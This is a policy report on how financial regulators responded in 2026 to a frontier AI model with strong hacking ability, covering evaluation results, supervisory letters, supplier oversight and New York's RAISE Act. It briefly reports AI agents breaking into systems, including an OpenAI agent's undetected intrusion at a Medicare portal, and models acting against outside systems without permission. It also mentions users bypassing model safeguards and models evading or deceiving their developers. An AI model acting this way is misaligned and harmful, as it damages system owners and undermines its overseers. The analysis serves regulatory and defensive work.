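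### The test that everybody cited

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results for Mythos on 13 April, six days after the model was announced. This gave officials evidence they could quote from a source other than the model's developer. Mythos solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

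British ministers cited the tests in their open letter two days later, and Ofcom cited them six days after that. Canada's OSFI linked to the evaluation in its bulletin, and the ESRB relied on AISI's network simulation in July. Several official warnings were therefore less independent than they look, because they rested on the same few tests by one small team. If AISI had made a serious mistake, regulators in at least Britain, Canada and the EU would have repeated it.

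AISI's first results probably understated the danger. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, and its account implies that AISI first tested the early one. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the power-plant simulation, which the version it first tested had failed. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version from the start, and the ministers had based their warning on a weaker one.

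### The Financial Stability Board asks for a briefing

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, so it was well placed to alert authorities outside the US and UK. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 governments six days after the announcement. The opening summary of the FSB's *FSB Chair Warns Of Rising Financial Risks Stemming From Middle East Conflict* (2026) covers the war, private credit, and currency and derivatives markets, but not AI.

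FSB representatives discussed Mythos two days later, during the week of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the FSB was collecting information from its members to share more widely. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who leads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said there was "no immediate crisis" but that officials still had work to do to assess the danger.

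On 18 May Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief FSB members, reportedly at Bailey's request, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the global financial system. An FSB spokesperson welcomed "engagement with Anthropic and other firms". It is unclear whether the briefing took place. The account of the FSB's 1 June plenary meeting names frontier AI as a new risk but does not mention a briefing (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

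On this timetable, the FSB's members would have heard from Anthropic at least seven weeks after the first report that it was warning American officials. Bailey was right to ask, but even as head of the main international body for financial stability, he had to ask a private company about weaknesses in the financial system, and the company was free to refuse.

### How long regulators took

The table shows the number of days from 7 April to each authority's first dated meeting or document for firms about the new danger. The last column compares those dates with 9 June, when Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general sale.

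| Authority | Action | Date in 2026 | Response lag in days | Timing relative to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Fed | Meeting with bank chiefs | 7 April | 0 | 63 days before |
| Ofcom | Letters to providers | 21 April | 14 | 49 days before |
| APRA | Letter to firms | 30 April | 23 | 40 days before |
| ASIC | Letter to firms | 8 May | 31 | 32 days before |
| UK financial authorities | Joint statement | 15 May | 38 | 25 days before |
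| New York Department of Financial Services | Two letters | 21 May | 44 | 19 days before |
| ECB | Letter to bank chiefs | 7 July | 91 | 28 days after |

The dates are well supported. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* places the Washington meeting on Tuesday of that week, 7 April. A later APRA media release confirms both Australian dates. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) confirms the British date, and Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* confirms the New York date.

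The 91-day figure overstates how long the ECB took to respond, because it measures the time until the ECB sent a formal letter with a deadline. Reuters reported on 15 April, citing a source, that the ECB was going to question bankers about the risks of Mythos, and in May the ECB was telling banks to fix flaws faster. If the questioning began soon after the Reuters report, the ECB probably took a couple of weeks to respond.

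Other authorities also acted before the dates in the table. APRA wrote on 30 April that it was already discussing the threat with the industry. The joint statement by Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury pointed firms to a webinar held the day before. Supervisors talk to large banks all the time, so a lag based on published documents makes those that prefer to contact banks privately look slower than they are.

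A short lag can also be partly due to luck. In late 2025, APRA had examined how large firms use AI, so it had most of a letter ready and could add a paragraph on Mythos. The Treasury and the Fed had a lag of zero partly because the bankers were already in town.

The last column is closer to what firms needed, which was time to prepare before other people could use such a model. Even this column may overstate the time they had, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement. On 30 April AISI published results showing that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as the version of Mythos AISI had first tested. Of the authorities in the table, only the Treasury, the Fed and Ofcom had acted before that day.

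These numbers don't show whether a warning worked. To find out, a supervisor would have to record when each firm, including the smallest, first understood the danger and what the firm changed as a result. No authority appears to have published such a record.

### Were there warnings before April?

Financial authorities had anticipated the general danger. New York's regulator published guidance on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from the seven countries, issued a statement on the same subject in October 2025. In December 2025 scientific advisers to the ESRB published a report on AI and systemic risk.

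These warnings were early but concerned AI in general, and a bank could not have learned from them that it would need to patch much faster by the following spring. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests and found a steady upward trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A forecast based on the trend without Mythos would have put a model of similar ability at around November 2026.

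A regulator that followed published test scores in the autumn of 2025 could therefore have told banks to expect such models in about a year. This is easier to say in hindsight, since Epoch AI did the calculation in June 2026 and some of its tests were new. But regulators also had other evidence, because Anthropic disclosed late in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

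APRA probably missed the best opportunity to give early warning. Its review in late 2025 found that large firms were not always patching fast enough for the new conditions. That finding was specific and useful, and it did not depend on Mythos. But APRA published it on 30 April, when Australian security officers had already had three weeks to read about Mythos. The finding would have been an early warning if APRA had sent it in January.

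### Who could use the model?

A warning about a new model is more useful to a firm that can use the model to examine its own software. At first, about 50 organisations could do this with Mythos. The FSB discussed Mythos in April amid concerns that financial systems outside the United States had little access to it.

Anthropic widened access to about 200 organisations in total on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close work with its partners and the US government. In the same post, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which means that at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

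Access could also disappear. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the US government first threatened export controls after learning that an organisation abroad had been given access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said it was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing the threat. When the government imposed controls in mid-June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. An Australian or European bank that builds its defences around an American model has to plan for the possibility that the US government might cut off its access.

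APRA asked large banks to share their tools and knowledge with smaller ones, according to Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026). The article attributes the request to the letter of 30 April, but the published letter doesn't include it, so APRA probably made it later. The request is a good idea because a small bank can benefit from what a large one finds without having the model itself.

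Banks may share too little if left alone, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Finding a flaw in shared software helps every bank that uses it, but the bank that looks for the flaw pays the full cost of the search.

Suppose a search costs $50,000 and finds a flaw that would cost the searching bank $30,000 and each of 20 other banks $10,000. The search would prevent $230,000 in losses across the 21 banks, but the first bank would lose $20,000 if it paid for the search alone. A supervisor could get the banks to share the cost, or ask for the results of searches they have already done. Those results would be the most useful form of warning because they would identify a particular flaw in a particular product.

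### Was the alarm justified?

The AISI test shows that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. The practice networks had no active defenders, as the Bank of England noted, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The test is more worrying for big banks' smaller suppliers than for the banks themselves, which would say they are well defended.

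Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the cost of such an attack. A full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for use. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5 and other leading models, and possibly as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek.

These are prices per attempt. If Mythos succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and uses its whole budget each time, a successful attack costs about $17,000 to $33,000. If it succeeds in 6 of 10, the cost is $8,000 to $17,000. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for the same attack, which would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour. Mythos was therefore more expensive than a person in this test. It still has an advantage for attackers, because few such experts exist and most won't work for criminals, while anyone with access and enough money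 can run a hundred copies of a model.

The $50 figure for an attack covers only the tokens, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Aldasoro and colleagues do not show that the cheapest models can finish the attack, and a low price matters little if the attack fails. Supervisors should worry much more once a model at that price can complete AISI's simulation, and they could ask AISI to tell them when one does.

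Epoch AI's June review found clear evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in computing credits to fund the search for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

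The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and most bank software has been checked far less. Epoch AI also thought that Mythos wasted less of people's time, because it generally raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

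Broader counts of vulnerabilities also rose. Aldasoro and colleagues found that newly published critical vulnerabilities went from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn that such counts also rise as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws.

The regulators' main advice, to patch faster, follows from the model's skill at writing exploits, the part of the announcement that has held up best. Around the start of September, The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* noted that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed attackers exploiting the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale. Perhaps the warnings helped, attackers were slow to adapt, or the safeguards on the best models worked. The available evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.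 The alarm was justified as a reason to prepare, but much less so as a forecast of the first five months.

### Did stronger models bring new warnings?

There is no public sign that a sector regulator wrote to firms specifically about GPT-5.5, Fable 5 or any later model because of its hacking ability. The strongest official reaction to Fable 5 was the export controls, which did not come from a sector regulator, though a financial official played a part. Axios reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent on 11 June to say that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and the controls followed the next evening. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Once again the warning came from a company, in this case Amazon, which is a partner of Anthropic and an investor in it.

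Regulators began to write mostly about frontier models as a class. The ECB avoided naming any model in its July letter, and in August APRA and ASIC published a checklist for boards. On 31 August Bailey wrote to the G20 again, and this time AI was prominent. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) reports that he asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority". Until then, financial authorities had mainly told banks to defend themselves. The Record notes that the letter followed several tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had acted without permission against outside systems.

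Sending banks a new letter for every new model would have been a mistake. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than its predecessor, and the advice would have been the same. Security officers who get the same letter every six weeks stop reading it. But regulators need a way to notice when the advice should change, for instance when a model can successfully attack a network that people are actively defending. AISI said in April that it planned to build tests with active monitoring and real-time defence. Those test results would be a much better reason for a new warning than a company's launch date.

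### What firms can tell regulators

Warnings can also come from firms. Banks, phone companies and others must report serious cyber incidents to their regulators, so a regulator could in principle notice that AI-assisted attacks had begun before anyone announced it. But although victims can see what an intruder did, they usually can't tell which tools the intruder used. Aldasoro and colleagues found that reported data breaches jumped in 2025 and that more of them were automated, but they warn that it is hard to learn much about the tools from such data, partly because attackers don't report themselves.

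The company that runs the model can see much more. Anthropic, rather than any of the roughly 30 targets, disclosed the Chinese campaign of 2025. OpenAI discovered its own agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by searching old records, while the portal's owner knew nothing about it. But if an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, no company is monitoring it, and victims' reports may be the only evidence.

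Reporting thresholds hide much of that evidence. Suppose an attacker uses a model to try one new flaw against 400 small banks. The attack fails at 380 of them, and security staff at the other 20 remove the intruder within an hour. No customer notices, so perhaps none of the banks has to file a report. In that case, the supervisor doesn't learn that somebody has tested a method on 400 banks and found out where it works. Ofcom had this problem with the nine cyber incidents reported to it in a year, a number it did not entirely believe.

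Lower reporting thresholds would reveal more, but hackers try to get into banks constantly, and a supervisor that asked to hear about every attempt would receive more reports than it could handle. Firms would also have to fill in forms while they were dealing with an attack. Supervisors have good reason to keep incident reports confidential, since publishing a weakness invites more attacks, but confidentiality makes the problem worse because other banks can't learn from the reports.

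A regulator could avoid much of this by asking firms only how soon after a patch is released someone first tries to exploit the flaw it fixes. Many firms could answer from records they already keep, and nobody would have to prove that the attacker used AI. The regulator could publish the industry median without naming any bank. If the median fell from ten days to one over a few months, banks would know that they had to patch faster, and by how much.

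## What can a sector regulator make anyone do?

A bank supervisor can make a bank do a lot without writing a new rule, but has much less power over the companies that build frontier models. As of early December 2026, European and British financial regulators could directly oversee important technology suppliers, but the suppliers covered did not yet include Anthropic, OpenAI or any other specialist AI developer. New York's financial regulator was due to gain some authority over such developers on 1 January 2027.

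### How a letter binds a bank

The ECB's July letter went to 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It created no new duty, but a chief executive who ignored it would soon have to explain this to the officials who read each bank's action plan, oversee its inspections and help decide how much capital it must hold.

Suppose a bank takes 45 days to install urgent patches on its internet-facing servers. In the letter, the regulator tells it in general terms to patch faster. At the next inspection, supervisors ask for the bank's patching records and see the delay. They then write a finding that the bank must fix the problem by a certain date, so it can no longer claim that the advice was meant for somebody else.

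Buch also suggested that banks review their risk appetite frameworks, in which a board sets limits on the risks it will accept, and include measures related to more frequent patching. No regulator has set a maximum patching time, but if a bank's board adopts a limit of 10 days and the bank regularly takes 20, the supervisor can hold the bank to that limit.

New York's Department of Financial Services wrote that some recommendations in its May letters go beyond the "explicit minimum controls" in its cybersecurity regulation. A firm can therefore decline one of these without breaking the law, but it needs a good reason. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask, for example, whether a firm has tightened its deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities and whether its risk assessment has led to repairs. The regulation also requires a firm's top executive and its security chief to sign a yearly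 statement that the firm complied or that says where it fell short, so both have a reason to update a risk assessment that predates Mythos.

All this depends on examinations taking place, so the American pause matters. It also depends on regulators having an existing duty they can cite, and the FCC had fewer of those after it withdrew its security ruling.

### When a firm does not comply

If a bank doesn't comply with a request, the ECB can turn the request into a binding decision and impose a penalty for each day the bank disobeys. Supervisors can also raise a firm's capital requirement. The firm must then finance more of its business with shareholders' money, which usually makes it less profitable.

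The Australian regulator APRA made Medibank, a health insurer, hold an extra A$250 million in capital after hackers stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers in 2022. The requirement began in July 2023 and was to last until Medibank had fixed the weaknesses in its systems. APRA used it mainly as pressure to make those repairs. That partly answers Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board, who reasonably doubted that capital was the right tool against cyberattacks, since money in reserve does not stop a hacker.

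Managers can also be personally liable. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure a key supplier was ready.

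That fine came five years after the failure, too late to help TSB's customers. Its value is as a warning to other managers. Because the case involved a botched change to a computer system, a technology chief who remembers it has reason to worry about patching too hastily as well as too slowly.

### Overseeing AI companies as suppliers

Under DORA, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the ESAs used these registers to identify the critical suppliers they now oversee directly. The criteria include how important a supplier is to the financial system and whether firms could replace it. The ESAs repeat the process every year, according to the law firm Linklaters' *DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*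 says that suppliers not selected can apply to be designated.

In November 2025 the ESAs designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the group included cloud, data centre and network companies and makers of specialised financial technology.

Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine is about €1.4 million a day, or €250 million over six months.

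A supplier does not face these fines for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or stop their use of the service. This threat is least believable against the suppliers that banks rely on most, because forcing hundreds of banks off a major cloud service could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There was no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reports that direct oversight could happen eventually.

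For now, EU regulators influence AI developers through the developers' customers. The law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that the ESAs' July statement puts no legal duty on developers. But DORA requires banks to include certain terms in their technology contracts, such as rights to audit the supplier, be told about incidents and end the contract. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier may also have to take part in tests in which hired experts imitate real attackers. Goodwin expects banks to ask AI companies increasingly detailed questions about their models' limitations, the companies they depend on, and how they report incidents.

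A bank can use a contract to get useful information about a model it buys, but the contract does not protect it against a model that only an attacker is using.

### Britain's list of critical suppliers

Britain has a similar but broader system, since the Treasury can designate any supplier whose failure would threaten financial stability, whether or not it sells technology. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, the Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators but can decide by itself. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the supplier together.

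The rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to designated companies, and there were none for the first 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Computer Weekly reported.

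The first four designations, in July, covered parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more followed on 17 November, including payments and market-data companies. The Treasury had met the cloud half of the committee's request but had still not designated a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft build AI models, but they were designated for their cloud services.

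Designated companies must obey rules on matters such as cyber resilience, changes to their systems and incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, regulators can punish a breach by publicly censuring the company, putting conditions on its services, or banning it from serving financial firms. It lists no fines, so British regulators have the same problem as their EU counterparts when banks can't do without a supplier.

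The Treasury may have good reasons for waiting. It wants to designate only a few companies, and regulators need to know which banks use which AI models for what. British firms will have to submit registers of their important suppliers from March 2027, which should help. But Business Quarter points out that a bank can depend on a model developer without contracting with it directly, because the model is built into another company's software. A regulator that checks only the names on contracts could miss that dependence.

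### What oversight of suppliers would miss

Both systems were designed to address the risk that a supplier banks depend on, such as a cloud service, will fail. Mythos posed a different problem in April, because the danger came from attackers and few banks had access to the model.

If Anthropic had already been a designated supplier, British regulators could have asked how reliable its service to banks was and how it tested updates. Their oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, so they could not have used it to stop Anthropic from releasing a model to the public.

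Designation could still have helped with early warning. One British rule requires designated companies to deal with regulators in "an open and cooperative way", and such a company might find it awkward to keep quiet about a new model that could break into banks' computer systems. It is unclear whether the rule covers a model outside the designated service.

Oversight of suppliers should be more useful for getting software fixed. Many banks wait for the same large technology companies to issue patches, so a recommendation to one such company could do more good than letters to 110 banks. Some of these companies are already on the EU and British lists, and Linklaters reports that the ESAs were discussing the AI threat with designated suppliers in July. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching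 by big technology companies.

### New York's law for AI developers

New York regulates AI developers more directly, through its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which applies to them whether or not any bank uses their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, eleven days before the Mythos announcement.

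The New York law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. Officials argued that the department already had experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The department, which regulates banks and insurers, will in effect house a small AI-specific institution.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law covers models developed, offered or run at least partly in New York. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

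| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Large developers | Review every year, publish major changes within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | No later than the model's release |
| Send the office a confidential summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
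| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs | Large developers | Every two years, or sooner if something important changes |

The financial regulator has little power to punish. It can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement, and collect any unpaid share of its costs. For more serious violations, such as hiding an incident or breaking the company's own safety framework, the state attorney general has to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the EU AI Office's fines can reach at least 3 percent of turnover.

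The office can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, but the law gives it no power to block a release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make and enforce rules as broad.

### Would the New York law have helped in 2026?

Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations on the day it announced the model. Under the RAISE Act, this would probably have counted as a release and required a public report. But the report would have been due the same day, so it would have given the department no advance notice.

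The confidential summaries are more promising because they cover models that a company is still using only internally. If one described a sudden improvement in a model's hacking ability, the department might learn of it weeks before the public. However, the summaries only have to cover risks from the company's own use of a model, such as the risk that it evades the company's control, and not everything a customer might do with it. The office must also restrict the summaries to authorised staff, so a bank examiner in the same department might never see one, although the office can choose to share the information with other public bodies.

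The definition of a catastrophic risk is another limitation, because it requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight, unless it has evaded its developer's or user's control. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the attack may not qualify even if it costs the bank more than $1 billion. A fall in the bank's share price doesn't count towards the damage.

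The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable either. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but the published account of the Medicare case describes no such deception. The 72 hours to report a qualifying incident begin only when the developer has enough information to recognise it, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in would not have counted.

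The law is therefore better at making developers explain their safety plans than at warning banks about upcoming models. The office could improve the law by asking developers for earlier notice of large gains in hacking ability, if its rulemaking authority extends that far.

### Did the letters change anything?

This account does not cover how many banks met the ECB's 31 October deadline for action plans, what the plans contained, or any later surveys, patching records or exercises. It therefore can't show whether the letters made banks safer.

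Banks did act, but regulators' letters may not have been the reason. JPMorgan had perhaps hundreds of people working on the problem in May, before the ECB sent its letter, and the bank had its own reasons to act after trying Mythos. Comparing banks before and after a letter would credit the regulator with everything they did because they feared the model.

It would be better to compare banks just above the ECB's size threshold with banks just below it. The ECB directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets, plus some others, and only those banks got the letter. If banks just above the threshold sped up their patching after July much more than those just below it, the letter probably made a difference. National supervisors would have to collect the same figures from the smaller banks.

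Supervisors would also have to choose the right figures, because much of what they can easily collect shows only that a bank has completed its paperwork.

| Evidence | What it shows | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The bank filed its plan on time | Staff can write a plan | Paperwork |
| The board discussed the letter | Directors heard the warning | Paperwork |
| The bank updated its risk assessment | Staff have reconsidered the threat | Paperwork, unless repairs follow |
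| Time to patch the slowest exposed systems | How long an attacker has to get in | Resilience |
| A timed recovery from backups | How long customers would wait | Resilience |
| A simulated attack by hired experts | Whether staff notice and stop an intruder | Resilience |
| Outages after patches | Whether the bank is patching too hastily | Resilience |

Paperwork still has some value, because a supervisor can use a plan with names and dates to ask why someone missed a deadline. But a bank could do everything in the first three rows without becoming any harder to attack.

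Averages can also mislead. Suppose a bank patches 990 of its 1,000 servers in three days but needs 100 days for the other ten because they run old software. The average is about four days, which looks excellent, but an attacker may need to break into only one of the ten. Supervisors should ask about the slowest systems, especially those exposed to the internet.

In the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, 109 banks answered questions about how they would handle a successful attack, and 28 of them also had to carry out an actual recovery test. Repeating that test with a faster, AI-assisted attack would give the ECB better evidence than another round of plans. DORA also requires some of the more important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks, but generally only every three years, and frontier models improve much faster than that.

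### Too few supervisors, and software nobody supervises

PayTechLaw puts the ESAs' staff for overseeing critical suppliers at about 30 people, fewer than two for each of the 19 companies. Colleagues from national authorities help with the examinations, but the companies include some of the largest in the world. Adding Anthropic and OpenAI to the list without hiring anyone would leave even fewer staff for each company. The staff would also need to understand how developers test frontier models, which a cloud specialist may not know.

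There are also doubts about how far EU regulators can impose their will on foreign technology companies, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. DORA requires a designated supplier from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there. Inspectors can visit that subsidiary, but the engineers who decide when to release a patch may work in Seattle and answer to managers there.

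Supervisors have no authority over much open-source software. A volunteer who maintains a small component may have no contract with the banks that use it, so the component is unlikely to appear in their supplier registers, and no regulator can order the volunteer to work faster. But a supervisor can make a bank find out which components it uses and isolate those without a fix. It could also encourage banks to pay for maintenance.

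Supervisors' existing powers cover a good part of the problem. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures reported under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Many of the rest presumably began inside the financial firms, where a supervisor can demand repairs directly. That figure covers failures of all kinds, so the suppliers' share for AI-assisted attacks could be quite different.

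Patching also causes failures. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 20 patches a month has about a 21 percent chance of at least one outage in a year. At 100 a month, the chance rises to about 70 percent. If testing less to save time doubles the risk of each of those 100 patches, the chance rises to about 91 percent.

The outages may be worth it if they are short and the patches prevent serious break-ins. Buch asked banks to make fixes quickly, keep their systems stable, and have enough staff to do both. But a supervisor that measures only speed encourages banks to cut testing. The ECB could avoid this by asking each bank to report both the time it takes to patch its most exposed systems and the hours of service its customers lose because of patches.

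## How could sector regulators and AI institutions work together?

A bank supervisor can find out how quickly a bank patches its servers, but it usually relies on others to learn that a new AI model has made patching more urgent. Several official arrangements could provide that information. Most of them connect financial authorities with each other, while the main American one, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, deals with individual software flaws. None requires an AI company to tell a sector regulator that its new model has dangerous capabilities.

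### Groups of financial authorities

In December 2021 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) recommended that European authorities prepare a joint response to cyber incidents and threats that could affect the EU's whole financial system. This led to the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF), which the ESRB asked the three European Supervisory Authorities to develop with the European Central Bank, the ESRB and national authorities. *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB's June warning, describes the framework as a platform through which financial authorities exchange information and coordinate. AI developers are not part of it, although the ESRB wrote in the same warning that no response would work without them.

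The framework should be most useful once an incident has begun. If a flaw in shared payment software took down banks in six countries, supervisors could quickly compare what they knew and avoid contradicting each other in public. They could also use it before an attack, since the 2021 recommendation covers threats as well as incidents. It is unclear whether they used it after the Mythos announcement. The EU's general framework for cyber crises is more relevant to a power company or a hospital. It is meant to protect governments, critical infrastructure and businesses of all kinds, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

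Financial authorities also exchange information and agree on general advice through two other groups that reach beyond Europe, the G7's Cyber Expert Group and the much larger Financial Stability Board (FSB). An AI developer can take part in either group only as a guest. For example, FSB chair Andrew Bailey reportedly requested a briefing from Anthropic, which would have taken part as a guest if it gave one.

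Kutler and Weldon report that Bailey said in May that banks were too interconnected for "a single sort of national approach", and that British banks had not yet worked out how to get access to Mythos. The events of June supported his argument. After the US government relaxed its export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The FSB can raise this with the American authorities, but it can't order them to let a British bank use the model.

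### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 42 days after President Trump called for it in an executive order. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the six officials responsible for it under the order, none of whom runs a health or energy agency: the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries, the national cyber director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA.

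The White House (2026) also mentioned open-source partners and infrastructure companies in its launch statement, but named no AI laboratory. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic had already promised to take part when it put its models back online at the start of July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the government would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws.

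A researcher who finds a flaw in a program that both banks and hospitals use can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. VINCE uses automation and AI to analyse the reports and put the most urgent first. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then arrange a coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish the flaw once a fix exists. Engineers from government and industry help with the fix. In July, officials were still building a way to tell affected companies about flaws without leaking them.

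The government may be able to help most by advising on which flaws to fix first. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign group is interested in hospitals, but a volunteer maintaining a small program doesn't. The clearinghouse could tell that volunteer which of 50 flaws to fix today.

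It could also tell companies how to protect themselves before a fix exists. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. A hospital that installed every patch immediately would still have been exposed for a week on average. During that time, it would need advice from someone who knows hospitals about which machines to disconnect and what would stop working as a result.

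Several experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle could handle many flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough funding for the analysts it would need, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first, and to turn to the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination. Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat have also set up coordination projects.

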